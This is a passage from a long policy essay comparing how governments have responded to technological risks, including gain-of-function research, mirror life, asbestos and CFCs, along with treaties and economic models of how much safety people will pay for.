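The controversy began in 2011, when Fouchier's team and a second team, in Wisconsin, announced that they had made versions of the H5N1 bird-flu virus that could pass between mammals. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it. In January 2012 bird-flu researchers agreed to stop such work for sixty days, but the halt lasted until January 2013, according to Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research*. The two teams had already finished their experiments when the halt began, unlike the biologists of 1974, who called for a halt before anyone had done the experiments they feared.

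During the halt, the US government issued its first policy on "dual-use research of concern", meaning work whose results could also do serious harm. Federal agencies had to review the projects they funded on fifteen pathogens and toxins. In October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and flu at federal laboratories, the government stopped funding gain-of-function work on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. This affected 21 projects, though the National Institutes of Health (NIH) later let ten of them continue.

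The government lifted the halt in 2017 and asked a panel in the health department to weigh the risks and benefits of the riskiest proposals. *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research* (Britschgi, 2025) reports that the panel saw only a handful and let almost all of them go ahead unchanged. It saw so few partly because the agency funding the work decided which proposals to send. NIH never sent the panel the coronavirus experiments it was funding at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. The system also missed research done without federal money. In 2022 Boston University defended a disputed study on the grounds that it had no federal funding, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Questions grow over rules governing risky pathogen research*.

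By then the argument had become tied to the dispute over the origin of COVID-19. Many virologists think the virus passed from animals to people, probably at a market in Wuhan where many of the earliest known cases clustered, though nobody has found an infected animal there. Others suspect a laboratory accident, because the Wuhan institute studied related viruses and China has not released records that might settle the matter. US intelligence agencies are divided, and most have low confidence in their conclusions. The suspicion has still affected policy. University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) lists concern about US-funded work in Wuhan among the reasons for new rules in 2024, though that work involved bat viruses only distantly related to the pandemic one. Jay Bhattacharya, the NIH director, and Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health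 secretary, have both asserted that gain-of-function research created the virus. Scientists and officials were already worried about such research eight years before the pandemic, so the case for oversight does not depend on that claim being true.

Zimmer and Mueller (2023) report that the government's biosecurity advisers had begun discussing reforms in January 2020 but put them aside to work on the pandemic. The policy released in May 2024 combined the separate rules for dual-use research and enhanced pathogens and extended them to more agents. Lipsitch gave it an A minus, according to Zimmer and Mueller (2024), but was disappointed that the public would learn so little about risky projects. Funding agencies would still decide which experiments needed extra scrutiny.

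### The executive order and the missed deadline

The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, and universities had prepared for it. On 5 May President Trump signed an executive order that required the White House science office to revise or replace the policy within 120 days (Congressional Research Service, *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, 2025). The order also required agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research" in countries such as China and to suspend such research in the United States until the new policy was ready.

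NIH suspended 40 projects that July. About half concerned tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese account of the dispute. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can treat it. Almost none of the projects concerned viruses. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist and fierce critic of gain-of-function research, accused NIH's virology staff of defying the order by not reporting their own projects. Whether or not he is right about the motive, NIH suspended much low-risk work and missed most of the kind that had prompted the order.

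The government missed its 2 September 2025 deadline for the replacement policy. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for NIH, told Britschgi that he saw no practical reason for the delay. Officials had argued over how much the public should see and whether agencies could bypass the rules on national security grounds. The government released a policy on 28 July 2026, almost eleven months late. Until then, American oversight had consisted for more than a year of a suspension that its own supporters thought NIH had applied to the wrong projects.

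### How the 2026 policy works

The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, prohibits federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. To fall under the ban, work must seek, achieve or run a substantial risk of at least one of seven outcomes:

- making a biological agent more harmful;
- disrupting immunity to it or the effectiveness of a vaccine;
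- making it resistant to treatment or harder to detect;
- making it more stable or better at spreading;
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects;
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
- creating or recreating an eradicated or extinct agent.

The work must also be capable of "significant negative societal consequences", such as a surge of patients that disrupts hospitals, or heavy trade losses in farming. Earlier policies mostly started from lists of pathogens, whereas starting from consequences lets this one cover an agent that nobody has thought to list. However, scientists can no longer tell whether the policy applies by checking a list.

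Anyone applying for federal money for life sciences research must state in writing whether the proposal meets or might meet the definition. If it might, the applicant and a committee of at least five experts at the applicant's institution assess the risks and benefits and write a plan for keeping the work short of the banned outcomes. A single government-wide review body then has 90 days to make a recommendation, or 30 in an emergency or a matter of national security. It must name its members, confirm that they have no conflicts of interest and publish an annual report. If funded work unexpectedly looks as if it may meet the definition, the scientist must stop and notify the funder within 24 hours.

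The review body deals with the main flaw of the 2017 system, in which the funder chose what the panel saw. But the process still begins with scientists judging their own work. Funding agencies check these judgements, and the review body may audit up to 25 per cent of "negative attestations", statements that a proposal falls outside the policy. The policy sets no minimum. Even at the maximum rate, a scientist who made one false statement a year for five years would have about a 24 per cent chance of never being audited (0.75⁵ ≈ 0.24). If funders received 10,000 negative attestations a year, auditing a quarter of them would mean 2,500 audits, which is a lot for a body that also has to review the risky proposals.

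The penalties are meant to compensate for this. An institution can lose its current federal funding and up to five years of future life sciences funding, and the government may treat one scientist's violation as the institution's. The policy also makes compliance "material" to payment under the False Claims Act, which lets the government sue for three times its losses. A severe penalty deters only if officials are willing to impose it. They might be as reluctant to cut off funding to a large university over one laboratory as juries in the 1840s were to convict careless steamboat crews.

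The policy's wording may cause more trouble than its enforcement. A proposal needs review if experts would expect a listed outcome with "a non-trivial likelihood", and it loses funding if the risk is "substantial", but the policy gives no number or example for either term. A footnote adds that the potential benefit to vaccines and treatments should be weighed against the potential harm. Whether the ban applies can therefore depend on the same risk-benefit judgment that the 2017 panel made. Lipsitch concluded that the policy's effects could "range from too permissive to too restrictive", as quoted in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*.

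Agency guidance may make the line clearer. Departments have 180 days, until mid-January 2027, to publish their own. A separate clause gave funders 120 days to explain the rules to universities and 90 days to set up the review body. The suspended projects have to wait for both, according to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

### What the policy does not cover

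The United States has no general law on laboratory safety. The main exception is a programme that controls who may possess, use and transfer certain dangerous agents. A company without federal funding can therefore do work that the policy bans in federally funded research, and the policy only "strongly encourages" it to adopt similar oversight. Universities that take federal money must report such privately funded work every year, so the government would now learn of a study like Boston University's but could not use the ban to stop it. According to the policy, Congress would have to pass a law to close this gap.

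Purely computational research is also exempt unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person on a restricted list. Scientists may use AI to design a new biological agent, and the rules apply once somebody proposes to make it. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that a White House group will monitor the field. The exemption makes some sense, because a design on a computer cannot infect anyone. But the design could be hazardous information, which the 2026 policy lists among the harms it is meant to prevent. Much of the 2011 argument over bird-flu research was also about information, specifically whether to publish the methods.

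An American funding rule also cannot stop a foreign government from paying for the same experiments. The policy bars funding for research in "countries of concern" and "encourages global cessation" of the rest. Fouchier worked in the Netherlands partly on NIH money, which gave American officials some influence over what he did. Withdrawing such funding gives up that influence. The Biological Weapons Convention prohibits making weapons but does not regulate risky research done for peaceful purposes, and there are no trade rules like the Montreal Protocol's to give countries a reason to join a common system.

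### Whether a ban is justified

Microbiologists object mainly to the policy's breadth. The American Society for Microbiology expects it to hinder the response to future outbreaks, and its strategy chief, Allen Segal, would prefer to spend money on safer facilities and training. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins University, thinks the policy is meant to discourage infectious disease research in general. In Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), the consultant Brenna Doran asks what specific gap another oversight committee would fill.

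The answer to Doran's question is that the funders were deciding which of their own projects outsiders should examine. The wider objection is harder to dismiss. Laboratories routinely study how bacteria become resistant to antibiotics, which relates to the third outcome on the list. The test of "significant negative societal consequences" should exclude most of this work, but the tuberculosis suspensions show how a broad definition can go wrong in practice.

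Supporters of the ban start from the possible death toll. When Trump signed the order, Bhattacharya said that the research "does not protect us from pandemics" and might cause one, and that the public could now refuse the risk. Ebright thinks an accident could kill tens of millions of people. On Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest estimate, a laboratory doing the most dangerous work would have to save more than 2,000 lives a year to justify the risk, and nobody has shown that any does. On Fouchier's estimate, it would hardly need to save anyone. The possible death toll supports a strict rule for the few experiments that could start a pandemic, at least until there is better evidence on the risk, but it doesn't support suspending research on tuberculosis.

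NIH (2026) also proposes to replace the recombinant DNA guidelines, which have been in force since 1976, with one policy that covers all biological hazards and sets fewer requirements for low-risk work.

### Mirror life

A footnote to the first of the seven outcomes reads "This includes creation of mirror organisms", so the policy also bans funding for creating them, though nobody has made one. Many molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth uses almost entirely one form of each, with left-handed amino acids in its proteins and right-handed DNA. A mirror organism would use the opposite forms throughout.

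Immune cells, many antibiotics and the viruses that kill bacteria depend on molecular shape. A mirror bacterium might escape most of them, infect people, animals and crops, and spread in the wild with few natural enemies. In 1992, after another team had made the first mirror-image protein, chemists at Purdue University pointed out that mirror organisms would be immune to attack by normal life.

Few biologists took notice. In 2019 about thirty synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest adventurous projects for the US National Science Foundation, including mirror bacteria. One participant, John Glass, said that everybody thought the idea was cool and that no immunologist was in the room (Ornes, 2026, *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*). That year the Foundation awarded $4 million to a group that hoped to build mirror cells, and funders in China and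 Europe supported related work.

The change of mind began with Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology whose research on the danger was funded by Open Philanthropy. In 2022 he described his fears to David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, hoping to hear that he had missed something. Relman consulted ecologists and immunologists, none of whom could reassure him. A larger group then spent months trying to disprove the claim that mirror cells would be catastrophic. In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning in *Science* with a 299-page technical report. They concluded that mirror organisms should not be created unless compelling evidence emerged that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. Some of the scientists had worked towards making such organisms, including Kate Adamala, who had shared the 2019 grant.

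Most of the knowledge behind the warning about mirror life had existed for years, but hardly anyone had put it together. Chemists knew how large their mirror molecules were getting, synthetic biologists knew how close they were to building a cell, and immunologists knew how the body detects bacteria. The European Environment Agency would call this institutional ignorance. A few worried people reduced it with a modest amount of money.

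### The response so far

Much of the early response has come from funders. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and several other US funders have said they will not pay for research aimed at creating mirror organisms. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium, but *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) found no sign of one by February 2026. Britain's main public research funder only added mirror biology to a list of topics with "potential misuse risk". In March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers warned that the ability to make mirror life was growing.

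Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, also helps pay for the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which organises much of the discussion, so independent checks are valuable. Germany's Central Committee on Biological Safety examined the 2024 analysis and supported its key findings, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

Other scientists are unconvinced. David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, argues in BBC Science Focus's *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (2026) that some mirror-image protein fragments have provoked strong immune responses in animals and that several common antibiotics should still work against mirror bacteria. Computer simulations by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British policy institute, suggest that few would. Andrew Ellington, a synthetic biologist at the University of Texas, expects mirror bacteria to compete badly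 with natural ones, and told Ornes that they were "about position 382" on his list of threats to humanity. Participants at a September 2025 workshop held a wide range of views on the threat and noted a lack of evidence, according to the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026).

The doubters may be right, and scientists can test some of their claims on mirror molecules without making a living mirror cell. But their doubts do not justify making one. Mirror molecules could become useful drugs that last longer in the body, whereas mirror bacteria seem to offer little that chemists could not get in other ways. A ban on creating the bacteria would therefore sacrifice little, even if the danger turned out not to be real. CFCs and leaded petrol were much harder to give up because people were already using them.

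Researchers disagree about how far short of a living mirror organism the work should stop. Adamala would draw the line at a mirror ribosome, a working mirror-image copy of the structure that makes proteins in a cell. Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China, wants to develop mirror ribosomes because they could make drugs more efficiently, and he thinks they are still very far from life. Sebastian Oehm runs a company working on mirror proteins but still favours a line well short of the final step, because even a small violation of a line drawn close to that step could be a disaster. The American footnote mentions only the creation of organisms, and almost nobody disputes that research should stop before that point.

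### How early this response is

Researchers put mirror life 10 to 30 years away, and nobody is known to be trying to make it. The warning is exceptionally early, but governments have acted before against technologies that barely existed or did not exist yet. At The Hague in 1899, several governments renounced shells designed solely to spread poisonous gas, when hardly any such shells existed. Germany attacked with chlorine in 1915, but released it from cylinders, which it argued were not shells. In January 1998, less than a year after scientists in Scotland announced that they had cloned a sheep, nineteen European countries signed a ban on cloning people. Nobody is known to have cloned a person.

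Mirror life is therefore not the first case in which scientists organised a response to a possible catastrophe from their own work, but it may be the one in which they acted earliest in the technology's development. The biologists of 1974 already had the technique they were worried about. Szilard made his appeal over nuclear fission in 1939, six years before the bomb, but he wanted to keep the discovery from Germany rather than stop all use of it. The mirror-life scientists were not responding to an enemy or an accident, and some were giving up their own projects.

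Governments look slower if the count starts from the first warning. The Purdue chemists published that warning in 1992, and the first binding rule, an American condition on funding, came 34 years later. Britain took about as long, 33 years, to regulate asbestos dust. For most of those 34 years governments ignored the danger of mirror life, and as late as 2019 some were paying scientists to work towards creating it. Nobody was harmed, because mirror organisms are very difficult to make.

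## Comparing the cases: is there a trend?

The table below lists seven of the cases by the date of their early warnings. It leaves out commercial aviation and nuclear power because both had safety rules almost from the start, so there is no single warning to count from.

| Case | Early warning | First binding rule | Effective control | Years from warning to rule | Years from rule to control | Harm in between |
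|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboat boilers (US) | 1817 | 1838 | 1853 | 21 | 15 | At least 1,254 deaths in ten of those years |
| Asbestos (Britain) | 1898 | 1931 | about 1980 to 1999 | 33 | about 50 to 68 | Part of an estimated 250,000 to 400,000 later deaths across the EU |
| Leaded petrol (US) | 1922 | 1973 | late 1970s | 51 | about 5 | An average loss of perhaps 2 to 6 IQ points |
| Recombinant DNA (US) | 1973 | 1976 | no harm to control | 3 | – | None known |
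| CFCs | 1974 | 1978 (US) | about 2000 | 4 | about 22 | An ozone hole that may last until about 2066 |
| Mirror life | 1992 or 2024 | 2026 (US) | no harm yet | 34 or 2 | – | None |
| Gain-of-function research (US) | 2004 or 2011 | 2012 | not yet | 8 or 1 | at least 14 | None established |

The wait for a first rule seems to have become much shorter. It was 21, 33 and 51 years in the three oldest cases, but only three for recombinant DNA and four for CFCs. The time from the first rule to effective control shows no such change, and was longer for CFCs than for steamboats or leaded petrol.

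Even the shorter wait for a rule is weaker evidence of improvement than it appears. Three of the four recent cases concern research, and their first rules were conditions on American government funding. An agency can impose such conditions without a vote in Congress, which passed none of the 1977 bills on recombinant DNA. CFCs are the only recent product in the table, and the 1978 rule covered only spray cans.

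### How the choice of cases distorts the comparison

These cases are not a random sample. Historians have written a great deal about asbestos and leaded petrol because the delays were long and the harm was enormous. Europe's early bans on lead paint are much less well known. The recent biological cases became well known partly because scientists spoke up unusually early. A list of famous cases would therefore tend to show slow governments in the past and quick ones in the present, even if governments had not become any faster.

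Successful prevention is also hard to see. In the 1990s programmers warned that many computers would fail on 1 January 2000, because old software stored years as two digits and might read 00 as 1900. Companies and governments spent about $100 billion on repairs, and very little went wrong. The psychologist Steven Pinker considers the warning a false alarm, since many countries and small businesses made no preparations and had no trouble either. The comparison is useful but not conclusive, because a firm that did nothing may have been running software that its supplier had already fixed. If it is this hard to tell whether a $100 billion programme prevented anything, there is little hope of counting all the smaller hazards that engineers noticed and quietly removed.

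People also identify early warnings in hindsight. Lucy Deane's 1898 report on asbestos is famous because asbestos turned out to kill people, and hardly anyone searches Victorian factory reports for warnings about dusts that proved harmless. The longer historians look, the earlier the first warning they are likely to find, which lengthens the lag.

In two of the recent cases, the length of the wait depends heavily on the starting date. The public dispute over gain-of-function research began in 2011, a year before the first federal policy. But in 2004 a committee of the US National Research Council had listed seven kinds of worrying experiment, including those that make a pathogen spread more easily. Counting from that report, the wait was eight years. For mirror life, the wait is 34 years from the Purdue chemists' remark in 1992, or two years from the warning in *Science*.

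Finally, some cases are unfinished, and leaving them out can create a false trend. Suppose that hazards in every period take 10, 30 or 50 years to control, each equally often, so that governments never get any better. By 2026, all the hazards that scientists warned about in 1950 are under control, after an average of 30 years. Of those from 1990, only the ones that took 10 or 30 years are under control, after an average of 20 years. Of those from 2010, only the ones that took 10 years are under control. The average lag among finished cases therefore falls from 30 years to 20 and then to 10.

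Statisticians avoid this mistake by recording an unfinished case as lasting "at least" as long as it has so far. Gain-of-function research then counts as at least 15 years, and climate change as much longer. Edward Parson notes in *Social Control of Technological Risks* that scientists had confirmed the potential importance of greenhouse warming two or three decades before it reached the political agenda.

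Only CFCs have both a modern warning and a date of effective control. They took about 26 years to go from warning to control, compared with 36 for steamboats, about 56 for leaded petrol and 82 to 101 for asbestos, but a single case cannot establish a trend. The table suggests that governments now write a first rule sooner, at least when they are paying for the activity they want to regulate, but there is little sign that they bring the harm under control sooner.

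### A random sample of 100 risks

One way to avoid the selection problem is to choose the risks at random. Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues (2005) did this in *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States* to find out which of the two was more cautious, a question that earlier researchers had tried to answer with hand-picked cases.

They collected every list of risks they could find in the English-language literature since 1970, which came to 403 lists with 11,992 entries. They removed risks from outside the United States and Europe, merged duplicates and dropped entries that were too vague or that no government could regulate, such as a friend not appreciating a gift. This left 2,878 distinct risks. Building the list took a postdoctoral researcher and six part-time assistants about a year. They then drew 100 of the risks at random and scored how strict American rules on each were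 relative to European ones in every year from 1970 to 2004.

Hammitt and colleagues found no significant average difference in caution between Europe and the United States, and only a modest shift towards greater European caution after about 1990. *Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants* (Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues, 2013) reports that the two were equally cautious throughout the period on a third of the risks. On about another 20 per cent, one side was always more cautious. On most of the others, relative caution shifted, slightly more often towards Europe. Only 5 per cent showed a "flip-flop", in which the United States was stricter at first and Europe later.

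The political scientist David Vogel argued from well-known cases that there was a large shift around 1990. Before then, according to The Regulatory Review, American rules tended to be stricter on risks such as pesticides, car emissions and new drugs. Those examples may well be accurate but untypical. Vogel claimed a complete reversal only for some risks, so the 5 per cent figure alone is not enough to refute him. The lack of a large average shift is better evidence against him. Wiener and colleagues found that each side was cautious about different things. Europe became stricter on genetically modified food and toxic chemicals, and the United States on mad cow disease, smoking and fine particles in the air.

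The study cannot show whether regulation improved, because it scored each side only against the other. If both had become twice as strict, the scores would have stayed the same. Most of its risks also came from academic research on how people perceive danger, and many, such as police work, have little to do with new technology. But it shows how badly a few famous cases can mislead. Researchers could use the same method to test for a trend in control lags if they found the three dates for each of the 100 risks.

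### Whether treaties work

Steven Hoffman, a specialist in global health law, and his colleagues spent ten years on a similar exercise for treaties, published in 2022. According to Hoffman on Democracy Without Borders, they searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that had measured a treaty's effects. His co-author Mathieu Poirier told Nautilus that about 82 of these gave enough detail for a meta-analysis, which statistically combines the results of many studies. The analysis covered 53 treaties.

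In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman report that only trade and finance treaties consistently did what governments had intended. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea and security had no measurable effect overall, and some may have done harm. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with more child labour, perhaps because repressive governments signed it for diplomatic credit and expected no punishment for breaking it. Treaties also seemed to work better when fewer countries negotiated them, and had larger effects at signing than after ratification.

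To compare outcomes as different as tariffs and torture, Hoffman's team converted each result into a z-statistic:

z = estimated effect / standard error

The standard error shrinks as a study gets more data, so a small effect in a huge dataset can produce a larger z than a big effect in a small one. Economists have trade records for thousands of pairs of countries, while researchers studying emissions or prisons have only about 200 countries to compare. This may explain part of the gap between trade treaties and the rest.

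Of four design features that the team examined, only enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, seemed to help treaties outside trade and finance. Complaints procedures, oversight and transparency did not. Down To Earth's *More harm than good* reports how few treaties had enforcement provisions:

| Policy area | Treaties | With enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Trade and finance | 20 | 9 |
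| Environment | 5 | 2 |
| Human rights, humanitarian, maritime and security | 28 | 0 |

Outside trade and finance, the case for enforcement rests on two environmental treaties. The conclusion is plausible, and the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions support it. But Poirier and Hoffman are too confident when they advise governments that other treaties without enforcement are unlikely to be worth the effort. The Sofia Protocol on nitrogen oxides did less well in their analysis than the trade treaties, yet a comparison with similar countries that did not ratify it suggests that it cut members' emissions by about 18 per cent within ten years.

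The meta-analysis compares kinds of treaty, not decades, so it cannot show a trend either. It makes the Montreal Protocol look like an exception. Governments have found its success hard to repeat, and in August 2025 their talks on a plastics treaty collapsed for a second time. Utrecht University's *Global environmental treaties are paralysed* summarises a commentary by Rak Kim and Peter Bridgewater, who call the general condition "institutional paralysis".

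### Technologies that people held back

Histories of accidents and late bans leave out technologies that people had good reason to use and largely avoided. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, describes three, which his colleague Jeffrey Heninger studied for the research group AI Impacts:

- **Solar geoengineering.** Spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere could bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by limiting global warming, at perhaps a thousandth of the cost. Climate scientists and campaigners have prevented most research on it, including small experiments.
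- **Nuclear power.** Italy banned it, and safety rules made American plants about ten times as expensive to build.
- **Human challenge trials.** Researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine quickly. Such trials might have brought COVID-19 vaccines forward by more than a month, but the first took place only after regulators had approved several vaccines.

Korzekwa thinks that social norms, backed by enforceable rules, were the main reason for restraint. Regulators also have a reason to be cautious, since people blame them for approving something harmful and give them little credit for approving something useful. Restraint can then sustain itself. Opponents of geoengineering experiments say that nobody has shown the technique to be safe, but showing that would require experiments. A single respected scientist can weaken such a norm, however. After the ozone chemist Paul Crutzen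 published a paper on geoengineering in 2006, the number of papers on the subject grew more than twentyfold in two years.

These cases show that societies can forgo something very valuable, but not that they were right to do so. Nuclear power kills far fewer people than coal, so slowing it down probably cost lives. Korzekwa questions how strong the temptation was, because many of the benefits would have gone to the public and not to whoever built the plant or ran the trial. The three cases were also chosen because restraint occurred, so they cannot show how common restraint is or whether it is becoming more common.

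### Parson's six types of risk

The kind of risk may explain more than the date does. Parson identifies three types of risk that societies have managed fairly well in recent decades and three they have managed badly. He attributes the difference to how knowledge and control conditions combine in each type.

| Type of risk | Record | Knowledge | Control | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar mechanism, even if the technology is new | Good | Strong | Improves as the harm grows | Ordinary air pollution |
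| Rare disasters in systems with embedded precaution | Good | Weak | Strong | Aviation, nuclear power |
| Catastrophe caused by research itself | Good so far | Very weak | Very strong | Recombinant DNA, particle colliders |
| Newly discovered mechanism | Poor | Weak at first | Weak, because the product is already in use | CFCs, acid rain |
| Harm that depends on how people respond | Poor | Weak | Weak | Smartphones, geoengineering |
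| Loosely defined technology | Poor | Very weak | Very weak | Nanotechnology, synthetic biology, AI |

Supporters of regulating familiar pollutants often lose the first round or two, but their chances improve over time because the harm becomes more obvious as the activity grows and engineers find cheaper ways to reduce it. Parson warns that this works only if the environment can withstand the delay. Loosely defined technologies pose a different problem. One name covers many activities with different dangers, so a rule that applies to everything under that name will restrict some harmless work and miss some dangerous work. For example, the American order on gain-of-function research led to the suspension of tuberculosis projects. Parson, writing in 2016, nonetheless placed gain-of-function research among the catastrophic risks that governments were well equipped to control.

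Parson's scheme explains why research got rules quickly, since funders can attach conditions to their money. It explains products less well. CFCs did harm through a newly discovered mechanism and were regulated within four years, whereas lead was a well-known poison and leaded petrol took 51 years. Parson could answer that he counts harm at doses previously thought safe as a new mechanism, which fits lead in exhaust fumes. But in 1925 the companies and the doctors disagreed about whether such small doses did harm, so it may be possible to classify a risk only after that kind of dispute is settled.

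The good record on catastrophic research may also be luck, as Parson admits. When physicists were building new particle accelerators near New York and Geneva, a few experts feared that collisions might destroy the Earth. Others reviewed the danger and were satisfied, and the machines ran without incident. Parson says such reviews can be seen as either responsible assessments or a ritual before a gamble. The physicists did have one good argument, that the Moon has survived billions of years of cosmic rays hitting it at comparable energies. The physicists who planned the atomic bomb had only calculations. *Planet in Peril* (Bess 2022) describes how they wondered in 1942 whether the bomb would ignite the nitrogen in the air, and how Hans Bethe and Emil Konopinski worked out that it could not. On the evening before the first test in 1945, Enrico Fermi jokingly offered his colleagues a bet on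 whether it would.

A shift toward harder risks can also hide a real improvement. Suppose governments used to take 10 years to control easy risks and 40 to control hard ones, and have since cut both times by a fifth, to 8 and 32 years. If the share of risks that are hard has meanwhile grown from a quarter to half, the average lag has risen from 17.5 years to 20. Many newer technologies are on Parson's list of hard cases, so something like this could be happening.

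### Why richer societies may buy more safety

Even without better institutions, people may demand more safety as they grow richer. The economist Charles Jones uses a standard model to show why. In Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, the benefit a person gets from a year of life is

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ)

Here c is consumption, meaning what she spends on goods and services in a year. The number γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal, and ū is a constant that makes being alive better than being dead, which counts as zero. Dividing u(c) by the benefit of one more dollar, u′(c) = c^(−γ), turns the value of the year into money. Dividing again by c expresses it as a multiple of her yearly consumption:

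v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c) = ūc^(γ−1) + 1/(1−γ)

When γ is greater than 1, v(c) rises with c. A rich person has already bought the things she wants most, so another purchase adds little, but another year of life lets her keep enjoying all of them.

If γ is 2, the formula becomes v(c) = ūc − 1. Americans typically value a year of life at about $250,000 and consume about $40,000 each, so v is around 6. Setting today's consumption at 1 gives ū = 7, and therefore

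v(c) = 7c − 1

If consumption doubles, v rises from 6 to 13. To avoid a 1 per cent chance of losing a year of life, an American today would give up about 6 per cent of a year's consumption, or $2,400. Someone with twice the consumption would give up 13 per cent, or $10,400, which is more than four times as much.

Jones also uses the formula to ask how long a society should run a technology, in his case advanced AI, that makes it richer but might kill everyone. If the technology raises consumption by a share g each year and has a yearly chance δ of causing extinction, it is worth continuing only while v(c) is below g/δ. Suppose g is 10 per cent and δ is 1 per cent, a figure Jones made up as an illustration, so that the limit is 10. When γ is 2, v(c) is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when c is about 1.57. Society should then stop after about four and a half years, having accepted a total risk of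 about 4 per cent. If γ is 1, v rises only with the logarithm of consumption, and society could continue for forty years, with a one-in-three chance of extinction. However, Jones notes that a technology that also helped people live longer could justify much larger risks even when γ is 2.

The basic idea has some historical support, since rich countries generally removed lead from petrol well before poor ones did. But the version with γ = 2 fails when applied far into the past. American income per person has grown about 18-fold since 1870, and putting c = 1/18 into the formula gives about −0.6, which would mean that Americans in 1870 were better off dead. With γ = 1 the result is about 3, or half of today's value, which is more believable. The direction of the effect is therefore more credible than its size.

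The model also treats society as a single person protecting herself. People will pay for a safer car because it protects them and their passengers, but they have less reason to pay for safety at a distant laboratory, where most of the benefit goes to others. The growth that makes people want safety may also come from the technologies that endanger them. Jones cites a 2020 paper in which Leopold Aschenbrenner suggested that humanity may be in a "time of perils", advanced enough to face great dangers but not yet rich enough to spend enough on protection.

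### Whether destructive power is growing faster than control

The philosopher Nick Bostrom is less confident that wealth will protect people. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial technologies) or grey (technologies with mixed effects). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody knows how to un-invent a technology. Nuclear weapons turned out to need uranium or plutonium, which are hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Physicists could not have ruled this out before they did the science, and no government had a plan for that possibility.

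If each major invention had one chance in 1,000 of being a black ball, the chance of drawing 1,000 without one would be about 37 per cent (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). The fact that we haven't drawn one so far is therefore weak evidence that the urn contains none.

In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord estimates that natural events such as asteroids and supervolcanoes have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying humanity's future in a given century. He puts the total risk for the present century at 1 in 6, nearly all of it from human activity.

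The number of people who hold a dangerous technology matters too. Bess points out that nuclear weapons need rare materials and large factories, give off detectable radiation, and have been held only by states. He expects synthetic biology and advanced AI to be far easier to make and hide. If each holder of a weapon independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a catastrophe with it, the total risk would be about 0.09 per cent a year with nine holders, the number of nuclear-armed states, and about 63 per cent with 10,000. Each of the 10,000 would have to become more than a thousand times safer to bring the total risk back to 0.09 per cent, so even a hundredfold improvement would leave it higher than with nine holders. Bess does not think this outcome is inevitable. He notes that airliners fly no faster than they did in the 1960s, although engineers have known how to build supersonic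 ones for decades, and he hopes that nations can gradually build stronger global institutions.

Pinker believes that talk of catastrophe is itself harmful. He blames the nuclear arms race of the 1960s on fear of a nonexistent Soviet lead in missiles, and notes that President George W. Bush justified the 2003 invasion of Iraq by the possibility of an Iraqi nuclear bomb. People also have a limited capacity for worry, and exotic dangers may distract them from climate change and nuclear war. Others may give up. In a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries, most of those who expected their way of life to end within a century agreed that people should focus on looking after themselves and those they love.

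The Iraq example is a serious challenge to the view that precaution does little harm, because a war, unlike a warning label on saccharin, cannot be reversed. Pinker is also right that a figure such as Ord's 1 in 6 is a personal judgement, since nobody can rerun history and count the outcomes. Any confident statement that the risk is tiny is a personal judgement for the same reason.

He is less convincing on the historical record. He points out that the world has dealt with atmospheric nuclear tests and the ozone hole, cut its nuclear arsenals by 85 per cent and reduced carbon dioxide emissions per dollar of output by 44 per cent. The last figure is a harm rate, and total emissions rose because output grew faster than emissions per dollar fell. About 12,000 nuclear warheads still exist, including retired ones.

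Pinker also argues that technology has made this a uniquely safe era, because people may soon be able to deflect an asteroid or cool a supervolcano. But he says that a typical mammal species lasts around a million years, which implies a natural extinction risk of about 1 in 10,000 a century, the same as Ord's estimate. Technology that removed every natural danger could not reduce the risk by more than that. It would make humanity safer from extinction only if the dangers it created, including nuclear war and engineered pandemics, added less than 1 in 10,000 a century. Eighty years without a nuclear war is far too short a period to show that they do.

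## Which past cases advanced AI resembles

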